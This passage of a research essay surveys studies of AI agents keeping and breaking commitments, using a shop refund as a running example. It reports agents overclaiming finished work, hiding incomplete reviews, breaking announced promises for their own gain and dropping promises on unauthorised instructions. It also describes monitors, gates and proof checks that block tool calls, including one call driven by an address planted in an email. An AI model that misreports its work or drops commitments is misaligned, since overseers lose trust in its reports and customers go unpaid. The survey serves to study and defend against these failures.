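| GPT-4.1 mini as judge | 6 to 9, depending on the set-up | 0 or 1 with full transcripts |
| GPT-5.6 Sol as judge, without the policy | 34 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol as judge, with the policy | 51 | 40 |

Im emphasises 11 conversations in which the agent made a forbidden change. The small judge passed 10 or all 11 of them. The trace check caught every one, but it couldn't have missed any, because a change counted as forbidden only if the reference answer didn't call for one, which is exactly what the trace check tests.

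The full set of 53 is a fairer test, and the trace check missed 29 of them. In 25 of those, the agent made a change when one was due but got the content or timing wrong. Paying 100 euros instead of 120 would be such an error. A recorded commitment contains the amount and the deadline, so a monitor that uses it can catch these errors. The trace check also depends on whether a change is due, which a benchmark specifies in its reference answer. A live shop has no reference answer, but a detached refund commitment in the ledger shows that a payment is due.

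The stronger judge was better than the small one, and newer models may be better still. However, giving GPT-5.6 Sol the policy document made it catch nearly every wrong decision but also mark most of the correct conversations as failures.

### "Refund completed" as evidence

An agent's own report that it met a commitment is easy to find in the log, but it can be wrong. In the incomplete reviews from *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, agents explicitly claimed a complete review in 52.8% of the reports and did not mention the gap in another 27.5%. The test was lenient, since it counted a file as opened if the agent had read a single distinctive line.

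Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects the researchers had planted in the files, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file. Requiring agents to use subagents led to more complete reviews, but when a review was still incomplete, agents hid this in their reports in 83% to 100% of runs, depending on the model. So a lead agent's claim that its subagents have finished is also weak evidence.

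These rates shouldn't carry over directly to refunds, because the five review tasks were long and deliberately demanding, while a refund is one short action. Reports from everyday work are more reliable, but still not dependable. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked 435 reports from real programming sessions and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.2% of them. Many such claims accompany real work. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result to the wrong place and reported "Done". A payments agent could likewise send a refund to the wrong account and report it as done.

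A report can also be true in a sense the reader doesn't expect. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) tested agents that learned partway through a task that another system would handle the next step. It notes that a model may then use "completed" to mean that it has nothing left to do, although the user's task is unfinished. On day 5, after handing off the refund, the support agent could report "completed" in this sense before anyone had paid the refund.

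Even a tool's reply may not show whether an agent kept its commitment. In *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a product return on a shopping site and received a success message that the researchers had forged. It declared the task finished without checking the order status. Four of the study's six text-based agents declared completion in at least 99% of such altered runs, and 54% to 85% of those runs had failed.

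Software can check reports against logs. Yang and colleagues built a detector on GPT-6 Astra that found 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. The same model found 60% when simply asked to look for unfaithful claims. Such a detector helps with long reports about code. For a refund, an evidence rule that accepts only the bank's record of the transfer is simpler.

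### Terms that need a judge

A bank record shows whether a customer received 120 euros, but no record alone shows whether a shop kept the promise "A colleague will give your complaint an adequate review within 5 days." A monitor can check that a colleague opened the complaint within 5 days, but no event in the log corresponds to "adequate".

One remedy is to replace the vague word with something checkable, such as "the colleague has opened every document in the file". But a poor review could then count as adequate. In the overclaiming study, agents that opened every file still missed nearly a third of the planted defects, and in 17.8% of those runs they read less than half of the lines.

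The alternative is to have somebody judge the review and to record the judgement as an event. The rules then work as before, so "the complaints manager found the review adequate on day 4" discharges the commitment just as a payment would. But applying the rules now establishes only what follows if the manager is right, and a different manager might have decided otherwise.

Im and a colleague judged whether agents had complied with a written policy, and they agreed on 65% of conversations. They then met, settled on a narrower criterion and tried again, and agreement rose to 74%, which is 0.31 out of 1 when corrected for chance. Annotators who weren't colleagues might have agreed even less. None of the four main automatic methods did better on this question than a rule that always answers "compliant".

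A monitor can at least show which part of its verdict depends on judgement. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) splits each policy clause into parts about place, time and the meaning of text, and checks each part separately. In its example, a medical evacuation aircraft may carry only what serves its medical function. The cargo field on its manifest contains only the word "cargo", but the free text mentions ammunition. Rules can check the route and the timing, but the text has to be interpreted. The monitor uses four verdicts instead of two, so that a component whose output is only a guess can't produce a definite refusal.

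The complaint can be handled the same way. If nobody has opened it by the end of day 5, the shop has broken its promise whatever "adequate" means, and the monitor can report a definite violation. If a colleague opened it in time but a model classifies the review as inadequate, the ledger should record "presumably violated", along with the model and the criterion it applied, so that a person who disagrees can redo that step without repeating the rest.

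## Blocking a breach before it happens

A monitor can report on day 8 that the refund is late, but the customer still hasn't been paid. Recording the promise in the ledger doesn't ensure that the agent keeps it either, because an agent can read its own promise and still do something else.

### Promises broken in games

In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models in six one-shot games from economics. In one game, each player has 5 tokens and chooses how many to put into a pool, which grows by half before the players split it equally. In a group of three, a token put into the pool returns only half a token to its giver, so a player always ends up with more by keeping it, while the group as a whole ends up with less. In the prompt, the researchers told the model what it and the other players had publicly announced, then asked for its actual choice.

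On average, the models broke their announcements in 56.6% of scenarios, ranging from 29.4% for Qwen3-30B to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash. The table shows who gained, assuming the other players kept their word.

| Effect of breaking the promise | How often models did it when they could |
|---|---|
| The model gains and the group is no worse off | 72.9% |
| The model gains and the group loses | 38.4% |
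| The group gains and the model doesn't | 27.7% |
| Neither gains | 19.3% |

GPT-5.1 then scored the written reasoning behind 20,428 broken promises. For most models, the majority of this reasoning showed little or no awareness of breaking a promise. Shi and colleagues conclude that the models were mostly optimising without reflection rather than deliberately deceiving anyone. But the prompt asked only for "brief reasoning", so a model's failure to mention its promise is weak evidence of why it broke it.

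The 56.6% is also hard to apply to a shop. The researchers assigned the announcements, the prompt told the models to maximise their payout, and breaking a promise carried no penalty. A player that always made the same choice, whatever it had announced, would break half its promises in the three games with two options and five-sixths in the three games with six. That averages 66.7%, which is GPT-5-mini's rate. Much of the 56.6% could therefore come from models ignoring announcements they had not chosen. A support agent that wrote its own promise and has instructions to honour it would presumably keep its word more often.

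### Recording a breach and preventing one

A ledger makes a broken commitment visible afterwards but doesn't prevent the breach. A *gate* sits between the agent and its tools and prevents breaches by refusing any tool call that would break a rule, as Sentinel does.

A gate needs more control than a monitor. It has to cover every route to the protected action, because a payments agent that also holds the bank password can bypass it. It also has to decide with the facts available at that moment, whereas an auditor can wait for the bank statement. When a gate makes a mistake, it stops legitimate work, while a monitor only produces a wrong report that somebody can correct.

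In *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026) describe a gate called ContrAgent. One example rule forbids refunds before approval and caps them at $42. If an agent with approval tries to refund $50, ContrAgent blocks the call before any money moves and returns the reason to the agent. They tested it with Gemini 2.5 Flash on customer-service tasks in seven domains, including tasks that the written procedure permitted and tasks that it forbade.

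| Set-up | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No procedure | 91% | 32% |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% |
| Second model judges each call | 24% | 98% |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% |

With this model, the gate improved on the prompt mainly by letting permitted work through. With the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the prompt blocked only 45% of forbidden tasks, while the gate still blocked 98%. The benchmark's procedures are already structured, so they were easier to turn into rules than an ordinary returns policy would be.

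### Why a gate can't make an agent pay

A gate can enforce "do not pay without approval" but not "pay by day 7". An agent breaks the first rule by making a tool call, which the gate can refuse. It breaks the second by making no call, so the gate has nothing to refuse. Stopping the agent doesn't prevent the second breach, because the deadline still passes.

ContrAgent handles duties to act in two ways. If a rule requires a particular action next, the gate rejects every other action. If a rule requires the action later, the duty stays pending, and ContrAgent reminds the agent at the end of the session. If the agent still does nothing, ContrAgent records a failure. The agent can ignore the prompting in both cases, and a refund may fall due days after the chat has ended.

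A gate could still have helped with the parcel refund by refusing the payment of 100 euros on day 6 and notifying the payments agent that the ledger entry required 120. A shop that allows instalments couldn't use that rule. And if the payments agent had never tried to pay, there would have been no payment call for the gate to correct.

Something else therefore has to prompt or perform the missing action. A reminder is the simplest option, but it works only if the agent responds. A more dependable option is a fallback actor, such as a scheduled program that reads the ledger on the morning of day 7 and pays whatever the shop still owes, in this case 20 euros. To make sure the program has money to pay with, the shop could reserve 120 euros as soon as the warehouse scans the parcel. This approach suits payments, but it helps much less with a promise that a colleague will review a complaint, since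 a scheduled program can't do the colleague's job.

### Checking a call with a solver

Rules that a gate can enforce are often hard to check because they allow a call only if something else happened earlier. Two systems handle this with a solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once.

Agent-C, which Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, checks each call while the model is still writing it. In one example, a customer asks about an order, and the agent may look it up only after a successful identity check that matches the order's owner. As the model writes the lookup call, Agent-C fetches any facts it needs from the shop's systems and uses the solver to test whether adding the call to the history would break a rule. If it would, Agent-C makes the model generate alternatives until one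 passes or the retries run out. Agent-C can go back and change a single argument with open-weight models, but it has to request the whole call again with closed models.

On τ-bench's retail and airline tasks, Agent-C raised compliance from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. The share of tasks completed within the rules also rose, from 71.8% to 75.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5.

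Agent-C scores 100% by design because a call that fails the check never runs. The score confirms that the software works, but not that the rules are written correctly. One policy allows a refund only to the original payment method or an existing gift card, but the published formula accepts any payment method whose name contains "gift_card". Unless the refund tool or another rule checks that the card exists and belongs to the customer, Agent-C could allow a forbidden refund and still score 100%.

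Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VIGIL*, use the solver to identify the offending call as well. VIGIL turns the agent's history into a list of events, each with an action, named arguments, an output and a success or failure status. A language model translates the written policy into logical statements about those events, and the solver checks each statement separately. The rule that every refund needs an earlier approval for the same promise becomes:

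⋀ₑ ( pay(e) ⇒ ⋁_{e′ ≺ e} ( approve(e′) ∧ number(e′) = number(e) ) )

Every payment e must follow an event e′ that approves the same promise number. Suppose the log contains an approval for promise 87, but the agent tries to pay promise 88. The recorded facts contradict the condition on that payment. The solver returns an *unsatisfiable core*, a smallest set of conditions that can't hold given the facts. Here the core contains only the condition on the payment for 88, so VIGIL can identify which call to block.

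The main test used 152 runs, of which 72 broke a policy and 80 did not.

| System | Violations caught, of 72 | False alarms, of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| VIGIL | 69 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, judging the whole run | 48 | 5 |
| Progent, which sets permissions for each tool | 40 | 47 |
| AgentSpec, which applies rules to each action | 34 | 12 |

VIGIL's lead over the model judge depends on violations that involve several steps. On AgentDojo, where a single call is usually enough to identify the violation, the two performed almost equally well.

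Li and colleagues trace the remaining errors to two causes. One missed violation took place inside a script that created an unencrypted archive and deleted the original file, but the log recorded only that the agent had run the script. In one false alarm, the translating model dropped the word "bulk" from a rule about bulk calendar changes, so VIGIL flagged the agent for moving a single appointment. The test used recorded runs, so it measures detection, not how agents would react to a block. VIGIL can block a call that lacks a precondition, but like ContrAgent, it judges an unfinished duty to act only when the run ends.

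### Requiring a proof with every call

In *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026), the parties agree on clauses that must hold throughout the job. A program called the Airlock holds the money and credentials, and it runs a call only if the agent supplies a formal proof that the call respects the clauses. The untrusted agent has to find the proof, which can be hard, but checking it is easy.

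Leaving out delays between request and execution, the agent has to prove this about a call to tool T with input i:

∀s, s′: ( View(s) = v ∧ C(s) ∧ D_T(i, s, s′) ) ⇒ C(s′)

Here v is what the agent can see, C is the set of clauses, and D_T is a model of what the tool might do. The agent must consider every situation s that fits v and complies with C. Every situation s′ that D_T allows during a call starting from s must also comply with C. A further condition rules out calls that D_T doesn't cover.

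Ciliberto and colleagues illustrate this with a travel agency's agent that arranges a trip for a family. The agent may spend at most 2,000 euros, send the passport only to the consulate, and book only hotels with a rating of at least 7. If it has already spent 1,800 euros, it can't prove that booking a room for up to 260 euros is allowed, because the total could reach 2,060. In their sample session, the agent tries to book a hotel that pays its company a commission, and later tries to send the passport to an address planted in an email. The Airlock blocks both calls without needing to detect the commission or the planted address, because the agent can't prove that either call is allowed.

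The paper's main theorem guarantees that the contract's clauses hold from start to finish for any agent, including a malicious one. The agency receives its 300-euro fee, which the Airlock holds in escrow, only if the agent has achieved the agreed goal. If the contract has a deadline, the Airlock starts either paying the fee or ending the contract by then. It can do this without the agent because it runs its own control step between the agent's calls, which ends the contract and returns the escrow when time runs short.

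The family can therefore be sure that the process will end, but not that they will get a trip. A shop could adapt this for refunds by placing 120 euros in escrow after the scan and making payment to the customer the default ending. The shop would need to set the deadline early, because the theorem covers when the payment starts, not when it arrives.

The theorem rests on seven assumptions. Some are about the Airlock itself, for example that its proof checker is sound and that the agent can't act outside it. Others depend on companies the Airlock doesn't control.

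| Outside party | What the guarantee assumes |
|---|---|
| Payment provider | It accepts only instructions sent with the Airlock's authority, and never charges more than the stated limit |
| Booking service | It sends only the kinds of reply that its specification allows |
| Hotel | It keeps a room that it has confirmed |

Ciliberto and colleagues suggest that the parties record who vouches for each assumption and which risks they accept. They also warn that if a contract requires a flight and a hotel but not matching dates, the agent can prove every step and still book a useless trip. A computer has checked the proofs in their paper, but they haven't yet measured whether agents can find the proofs needed for real tasks quickly and cheaply enough.

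### Compliance as a probability

*Agent Behavioral Contracts*, by Bhardwaj (2026), asks for less than certainty. It separates hard rules, which the agent must never break, from soft rules, which it may break if it recovers quickly. An agent meets the standard (p, δ, k) if two things are true:

- With probability at least p, it keeps every hard rule at every step.
- With probability at least p, whenever the share of soft rules it is keeping falls below 1 − δ, the share returns to that level within k steps.

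Recovery makes a large difference over a long session. If an agent complies with probability 0.99 independently at each step, its chance of getting through 100 steps without a breach is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If it repairs 95% of its breaches in time, the chance that it leaves no breach unrepaired is at least 1 − 100 × 0.01 × 0.05, or 95%. In 1,980 sessions with seven models, compliance with hard rules ranged from 88% to 100%, while recovery ranged from 17% to 100%.

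This measure may help a company choose between agents, but it does little to protect a particular creditor. With ten soft rules and δ = 0.1, an agent can break one rule, such as "tell customers when their refund is late", for the whole session and still meet the soft standard.

### Commitments that should stay breakable

Bhardwaj's soft rules do reflect the fact that it is sometimes better to break an ordinary promise and make up for it.

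Circumstances can change after a promise is made. Suppose the customer's bank warns the shop on day 6 that a thief has taken over the account due to receive the refund. The fallback program would pay the thief on day 7. An employee who waited for the customer to confirm a new account would miss the deadline, but the customer would probably be grateful. The shop could have written an exception for stolen accounts into the commitment, but only if somebody had anticipated the problem. Ciliberto and colleagues accept that no contract specifies everything its parties care about.

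Duties can also conflict. If a shop owes two customers 120 euros each by tonight and has only 150 euros, it can't keep both promises. If a gate refused every payment that would leave the shop unable to keep another promise, it would refuse both, and neither customer would be paid. A person could pay one customer now and compensate the other for waiting. ContrAgent can check in advance whether its rules contradict each other, but this conflict arises because the shop has too little money to keep two reasonable promises.

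Sometimes keeping a promise costs too much. A shop that promised a replacement kettle by Friday might have to pay a courier 200 euros to deliver it on time. Both sides might prefer delivery on Monday and a 10-euro voucher. Contract lawyers call a related idea "efficient breach".

The danger is that the debtor decides when its own breach is justified. In the games, models took more than a third of their chances to gain at the group's expense. A commitment that can be broken still needs a ledger entry marked "violated", a recorded reason for the breach, and a remedy the debtor can't waive for itself.

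This argument fails when no remedy can repair the harm. If an agent sends a passport to a stranger or deletes the only copy of a file, a voucher won't undo it. Ciliberto and colleagues give this as a reason to prevent breaches instead of relying on compensation. The check also has to come before the tool runs because, as Xiao and colleagues note, hiding a tool's result from the agent doesn't reverse what the tool has already done.

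Wrongly allowing a deletion can destroy the file, while wrongly refusing one usually just causes a delay, so it makes sense to block the call and send it to someone with authority to approve it. But if an agent needs to close a valve during a leak, waiting for approval could cause irreversible damage. For each kind of action, the designer has to consider which mistake somebody could still correct. A late refund is easy to correct, so the shop can let an employee stop the fallback payment, provided the ledger still records the missed deadline.

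## Cancelling and changing a commitment

An employee who stops the fallback payment on day 7 delays the refund, but the shop still owes it. The debt ends early only if someone with the power to release the shop does so. An auditor who finds the refund marked "released on day 6" can't tell whether the debt ended then unless the ledger also records who cancelled it. If the customer wrote that she no longer wanted the money, the shop owed nothing. If the shop's sales manager told the support agent to forget about it, the shop still owed 120 euros and broke its promise when day 7 ended.

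### Who has standing

*Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* defines standing over a commitment c as membership of a set:

St(c) = {y} ∪ {z : y named z to decide on c} ∪ {z : π lets z release c}

Here y is the creditor and π is the operator's policy. The set contains the creditor, anyone the creditor has named to decide, and anyone the policy authorises. If the customer writes "my sister will deal with this refund while I'm in hospital", the sister gains standing over the refund but not over the customer's other orders. The sales manager has no standing, regardless of seniority.

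The definition comes from a study of office assistants, where the company sets the policy for every employee the assistant makes promises to. A shop that sets the policy for its customers is also the debtor, and it shouldn't be able to release itself. The policy part of the set should therefore probably include only people whom the law or the agreed terms of sale authorise.

People without standing to cancel a commitment can still provide useful information. If a colleague reports that the customer no longer wants a refund, the agent should confirm this with the customer. If the colleague says that the customer's bank account is closed, the agent should check whether it is. A colleague who has no standing to cancel the refund also can't reinstate it after the customer has cancelled.

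### Why rank and recency give wrong answers

Most research on conflicting messages to an agent is about whose instruction should win, which is usually decided by a ranking. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) assigns each instruction a privilege level. The model should follow the instruction with the higher level, or the later one if the levels are equal. Frontier models fully succeeded on only about 40% of the 853 tasks, which had up to 12 levels. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) assigns each user an authority level from 1 to 10, so a chief executive's order to halt a project overrides an engineer's request to continue. The 26 models tested performed substantially worse when users disagreed.

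*Harness-MU* (2026) uses a separate planning step to apply a fixed ranking. If a user with authority 10 wants a letter to end "Yours sincerely" and a user with authority 4 wants "Best regards", the letter ends "Yours sincerely". An earlier version of OpenAI's rules for its models also combined rank and recency. According to *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, it ranked the platform above the developer and the developer above the user, and within a level it ranked explicit instructions above implicit ones, then later ones above earlier ones.

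Ranking makes sense for the letter because the letter can have only one ending. But a manager who says "don't book that room for Alice" is trying to cancel a promise made to someone else. The table compares three rules for this case, assuming that no policy gives the manager special powers.

| What happens | Standing | Last speaker wins | Higher rank wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| The creditor cancels | Drop | Drop | Drop |
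| A colleague the creditor named cancels | Drop | Drop | Keep |
| The creditor's manager cancels | Keep | Drop | Drop |
| Another colleague cancels | Keep | Drop | Keep |
| The creditor cancels, then a colleague says to go ahead | Drop | Keep | Drop |

Anthropic's guidance for Claude ranks principals, but Askell and colleagues write that the order is "not a strict hierarchy" because users are entitled to some things that operators can't override. They also want Claude to comply with a request to pause if it really comes from Anthropic. A pause stops the agent from acting but doesn't cancel anyone's obligations. If Anthropic paused the support agent on day 6, the shop would still owe the refund by the end of day 7 and would need another way to pay it.

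### Six models and 1,440 episodes

*Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* tests whether models track who has standing to release a promise, using 1,440 episodes set in a company chat. In each episode, an employee asks the assistant to do something once a condition holds, such as ordering 12 monitor arms when the supplier's quote arrives. The script supplies the assistant's promise, so its wording doesn't depend on who cancels later. Somebody then cancels in some episodes but not others, and the condition comes true after a short or long stretch of unrelated messages. The assistant can message the creditor at any point, and the creditor's scripted reply is truthful.

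The episodes combine fifteen situations, eight kinds of task, three wordings, two lengths of wait and two system prompts. One system prompt has no rule about cancellations. The other includes a paragraph that allows only the requester, or a delegate the requester names, to cancel. Under this rule, a manager cannot cancel by default, and the assistant should check a cancellation from anyone else with the requester and tell the requester if a delegate cancels.

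The study separates two errors. In an *unauthorised release*, the agent drops a promise because someone without standing tried to cancel it, and doesn't ask the creditor first. In an *override*, the agent carries out a promise after the creditor or a named delegate has released it. An agent could avoid the first error by never dropping a promise, or the second by dropping every promise, so each error rate means little without the other.

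The researchers used some episodes to tune their prompts and report results on the other 1,080. Each cell below gives the rate without the policy, then with it. The last column covers cases in which a bystander told the assistant to go ahead after the creditor had cancelled.

| Model | Dropped though nobody cancelled | Unauthorised release | Override | Obeyed the bystander |
|---|---|---|---|---|
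| Qwen3.5-9B | 8%, 6% | 18%, 13% | 67%, 62% | 94%, 89% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 8%, 6% | 19%, 5% | 53%, 43% | 100%, 94% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64%, 67% | 61%, 56% | 32%, 25% | 67%, 44% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 31%, 25% | 64%, 21% | 4%, 8% | 72%, 11% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 36%, 28% | 58%, 24% | 21%, 49% | 72%, 44% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 17%, 17% | 28%, 1% | 0%, 0% | 8%, 0% |

Small models often carried out promises that the creditor had cancelled. Without the policy, Qwen3.5-9B did so in 69% of the runs where the creditor cancelled directly. In one of these runs, it replied "Understood. I won't book Maple for Friday" and booked the room a few messages later. Llama instead dropped promises that were still in force. It did so about as often when nobody had tried to cancel as when someone without standing had tried, so it seems mostly to have forgotten them.

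The larger models kept track of cancellations but accepted them from people who had no authority to cancel. Without the policy, Qwen3.8-27B dropped the promise in 89% of runs after an ordinary colleague directly cancelled it, and GPT-6.1 Sol did so in 83%. Sol's overall rate is lower because it usually checked with the creditor when a colleague only hinted at a cancellation or when the message came from a bot.

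Sol also dropped the promise more often after a manager's hint (86% of runs) than after a colleague's (22%). The researchers don't count obeying managers as an error in the runs without a policy, because there is no single right answer to whether a manager may cancel an employee's request.

The written policy nearly eliminated unauthorised release in Sol and reduced it sharply in Qwen3.8-27B. But it did little to reduce overrides in the small models, and GPT-6 Luna's override rate more than doubled. A company that tested only whether strangers could cancel promises would have missed this increase and judged the policy a success for Luna.

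Without the policy, every model except Sol wrongly followed the bystander's "go ahead after all" in at least two-thirds of runs. Many models acted immediately, without waiting for the original condition, and Qwen3.5-9B did this in 83% of its runs. A ledger should therefore require standing to revive a promise as well as to cancel it.

The evidence that larger models make a different error comes mainly from the two Qwen models, which also ran at different numerical precision and on different server software. A second comparison, with step-by-step reasoning turned on and off, supports it. Turning reasoning on in Gemma cut its override rate from 53% to 9% but raised its rate of unauthorised release, after subtracting ordinary forgetting, from 11% to 46%. Qwen3.5-9B changed in the same direction. Keeping better track of a conversation seems to make a model more likely to act on the last thing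 anyone told it, unless it also has a rule about who may cancel a commitment.

Some of the forgetting is an artefact of one task, which asked the assistant to post an announcement but didn't supply the text. Sol asked for the text and never posted the announcement, which explains all of its 17% forgetting rate. Leaving that task out makes unauthorised release by the larger models clearer and doesn't change the main conclusions.

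### A rule, an owner and a status

The researchers next gave the models extra information, without the full policy, to find out which missing information caused which error. One version added the *principle* that a promise belongs to the person who received it, and that only that person or someone they name can release it. Another showed a *record of ownership* after every message, listing the promise, its creditor and any delegates. A third added a *record of status*, which marked the promise as either "open" or "released by" a named person. The researchers filled in both records correctly themselves, so the results show how much accurate records could help.

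| Error and model | No help | Principle | Ownership | Ownership and status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised release, Qwen3.8-27B | 64% | 37% | 10% | 10% |
| Unauthorised release, GPT-6 Luna | 58% | 55% | 19% | 10% |
| Override, Qwen3.5-9B | 67% | 72% | 63% | 24% |
| Override, Gemma-4-12B | 53% | 46% | 74% | 32% |
| Override, GPT-6 Luna | 21% | 33% | 37% | 3% |

Showing who owned the commitment made the models less willing to let others cancel it. Showing the owner also increased overrides in Gemma and Luna, because the record still listed the commitment as open after the creditor had cancelled it. Adding the commitment's status cut overrides by more than half in three models, but not in Llama.

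Nobody fills in the right answers for a working agent, so the researchers had five of the models keep their own ledger. They left out Sol because it almost never overrode a cancellation. The agent could add a promise and later mark it open, released, done or on hold, and it saw the ledger after every message. This nearly eliminated overrides in four of the five models. The override rate fell from 67% to 6% for Qwen3.5-9B, from 53% to 4% for Gemma, from 21% to zero for Luna and from 4% to zero for Qwen3.8-27B, but only from 32% to 24% for Llama.

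However, the agents also recorded cancellations that should have had no effect. Without the policy, they recorded a message from someone without standing as a release in 42% of runs for Luna and up to 85% for Llama. They then acted on these entries. Gemma's unauthorised releases, net of forgetting, rose from 11% to 55%. For an auditor, such an entry is worse than none, because it makes the agent appear to have been free to drop the promise.

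Adding the policy cut wrongful entries to zero for Luna, 1% for Qwen3.8-27B and 14% for Gemma, but they remained at 46% for Qwen3.5-9B and 68% for Llama. The next table shows strict accuracy, the share of episodes in which the agent did everything right, which in some episodes included telling the creditor why it had dropped the promise.

| Model | Neither | Policy | Ledger | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
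| Qwen3.5-9B | 32% | 44% | 33% | 48% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 35% | 63% | 39% | 73% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 36% | 59% | 35% | 67% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25% | 35% | 27% | 40% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 29% | 49% | 43% | 83% |

Every model did best with both, but only Luna improved enough over the policy alone, from 49% to 83%, that the statistical intervals don't overlap. The other four models gained 4 to 10 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

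I find the error rates more convincing than these totals. The ledger removed overrides that the policy had left in place, and the policy prevented many of the wrongful entries that agents made when they had only the ledger. An agent needs both, because a system prompt can specify who may release a promise, but a ledger is needed to record whether someone has released a particular one. The ledger also shows the model the current status at every step, which matters because models can follow prompt instructions less reliably over a long conversation.

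In the study, the ledger with the policy also matched or beat the best of the records the researchers had filled in. That comparison favours the ledger because the agents with the correct records didn't have the policy, and only the policy included the instruction to notify the creditor when a delegate cancelled, a step that strict accuracy requires. The chats were also scripted, and only the creditor answered the assistant's questions.

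A company could enforce the rule in software instead of relying on the model to apply it. Chat software usually identifies which account sent a message, so the program that stores the ledger could mark a promise as released only if the sender had standing. A gate could then block the agent from carrying out a released promise. The study didn't test this design, but it should prevent many of these errors. The model would still have to identify "looks like we won't need a room after all" as a cancellation.

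### When permission to cancel ends

A delegate's standing can end too, so the ledger needs to record the source of that standing. *ResidualAuth* (2026) shows why with two nearly identical histories. In both, an administrator lets a manager use a chat channel, and the manager passes this permission to an agent. The agent then receives a second permission, from the administrator in the first history and from the manager in the second. Later, the administrator withdraws the manager's permission. The agent may still post in the first history, because the administrator's direct permission survives, but not in the second, because both of its permissions depended on the manager's.

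The same can happen with a refund. Suppose the customer lets her sister decide whether to release the refund commitment and name a substitute, and the sister names a friend. If the customer later removes the sister, the friend keeps this authority only if the customer also named the friend directly. A ledger that contains only "friend: may release" doesn't show who named the friend, so an auditor can't tell whether the authority still holds.

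*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) studied agents whose permission could end while they were working. Notices and status checks helped the agents follow the rule, but permission can be withdrawn after an agent's last check, so the service that carries out the action has to check authority again when it acts. A ledger should likewise check the sister's standing when it records the release, and store the time. If the customer removes her an hour later, the earlier release should still count.

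### Changing the terms without losing a promise

The parties often want to change a commitment instead of ending it. Suppose the shop's deadline to pay the customer 120 euros is day 7. On day 6 it asks for more time, and she agrees to wait until day 10. If the shop overwrites the date, an auditor can't tell what the original deadline was or whether the customer agreed to move it.

The shop may also have promised a 10-euro voucher if it violates the refund commitment. This promise is easy to forget because nothing is due under it yet. If a new refund commitment replaces the old one, the shop can no longer violate the old one, so the voucher promise would expire without anyone having discussed it.

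Wang and colleagues designed their collaboration contracts partly to prevent this. In their main example, a road closure delays goods that a buyer has promised to pay for after accepting them. The companies need to set a new delivery date and decide what happens to the payment promise, whose antecedent is still pending.

Before changing the agreement, a program lists every commitment in the ledger that hasn't ended, including any with a pending antecedent. Call this list K. The proposed amendment must include a mapping

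μ : K → D

that gives each commitment one of five treatments, with grounds for the choice.

| Treatment | Effect |
|---|---|
| Carry | The commitment continues unchanged |
| Discharge | It ends because the debtor achieved the result |
| Excuse | It ends under an exception in the agreement |
| Breach | The ledger records it as violated |
| Waive | Someone with authority releases it |

The program takes K from the ledger, so an agent can't remove a commitment by leaving it out of its proposal. If any commitment lacks a valid treatment, the program rejects the whole amendment and the old terms stay in force. Otherwise the new terms and the treatments of the old commitments take effect together.

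"Carry" doesn't cover a new deadline, because the terms have changed. The shop has to end the old refund commitment on proper grounds and create a new one. A later version of Wang and colleagues' software does this in one step, marking the old entry "superseded" and linking it to its replacement. The shop also has to replace the voucher promise, whose condition refers to the old refund, unless the customer agrees to give up that promise.

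The program works out whose rights or duties would change and requires each of those parties to confirm the exact proposed text. Each confirmation contains a hash, a short code computed from the full text, so changing any term afterwards invalidates the confirmation. Silence doesn't count as consent, and neither does a conditional offer such as "we can expedite if the buyer pays the extra freight". The old deadlines still apply while the parties negotiate.

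Some changes don't need an amendment. If the original agreement allows a two-day extension after a transport disruption, a party can use it by showing that the disruption happened. The program records the extension as an event and leaves the original terms unchanged.

Wang and colleagues demonstrated the full process in one simulated order involving a buyer, a supplier and a logistics company. The order was for 75 units by time 65. The agreement took effect at time 64 and shipping took two time units, so the first delivery was bound to be late. The program had checked only that the deadline was in the future. Twenty units arrived at time 72, and then a route closed. At time 94 the parties agreed on a new route, a freight fee and a deadline of 109, and the buyer explicitly waived the earlier lateness. The ledger kept the old commitment and credited the 20 units to the new one, and the other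 55 arrived at time 100. The researchers stopped developing the system after a successful run, so the result shows that the process can work but not how often it does.

### Testing the amendment check

Wang and colleagues also tested each safeguard separately in simulated business cases, using agents based on one mid-sized Qwen model. For each safeguard, they ran 50 ordinary cases and 50 challenge cases with a trap, such as an amendment that omits a commitment. They ran every case with and without the safeguard. A run counted as correct if every commitment was treated as expected in the final ledger.

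| Safeguard | Challenge cases correct with it, without it | Ordinary cases correct with it, without it |
|---|---|---|
| Take the list of commitments from the ledger | 37, 16 | 30, 30 |
| Keep commitments with pending antecedents on the list | 1, 10 | 29, 21 |
| Create new commitments in the same step | 0, 0 | 31, 35 |
| Require every affected party to sign before closing | 31, 37 | 30, 30 |
| Several safeguards together | 30, 41 | 31, 35 |

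The first row shows the main positive result: agents handled 74% of the challenge cases correctly when the list came from the ledger, compared with 32% when the proposal could determine it. The difference is too large to plausibly be chance. The check did more than catch omissions at the end. In 24 cases only the run with the safeguard succeeded, and in 17 of those the run without it had already gone wrong by looping or stopping early. Feedback from the check may have helped the agents stay on course.

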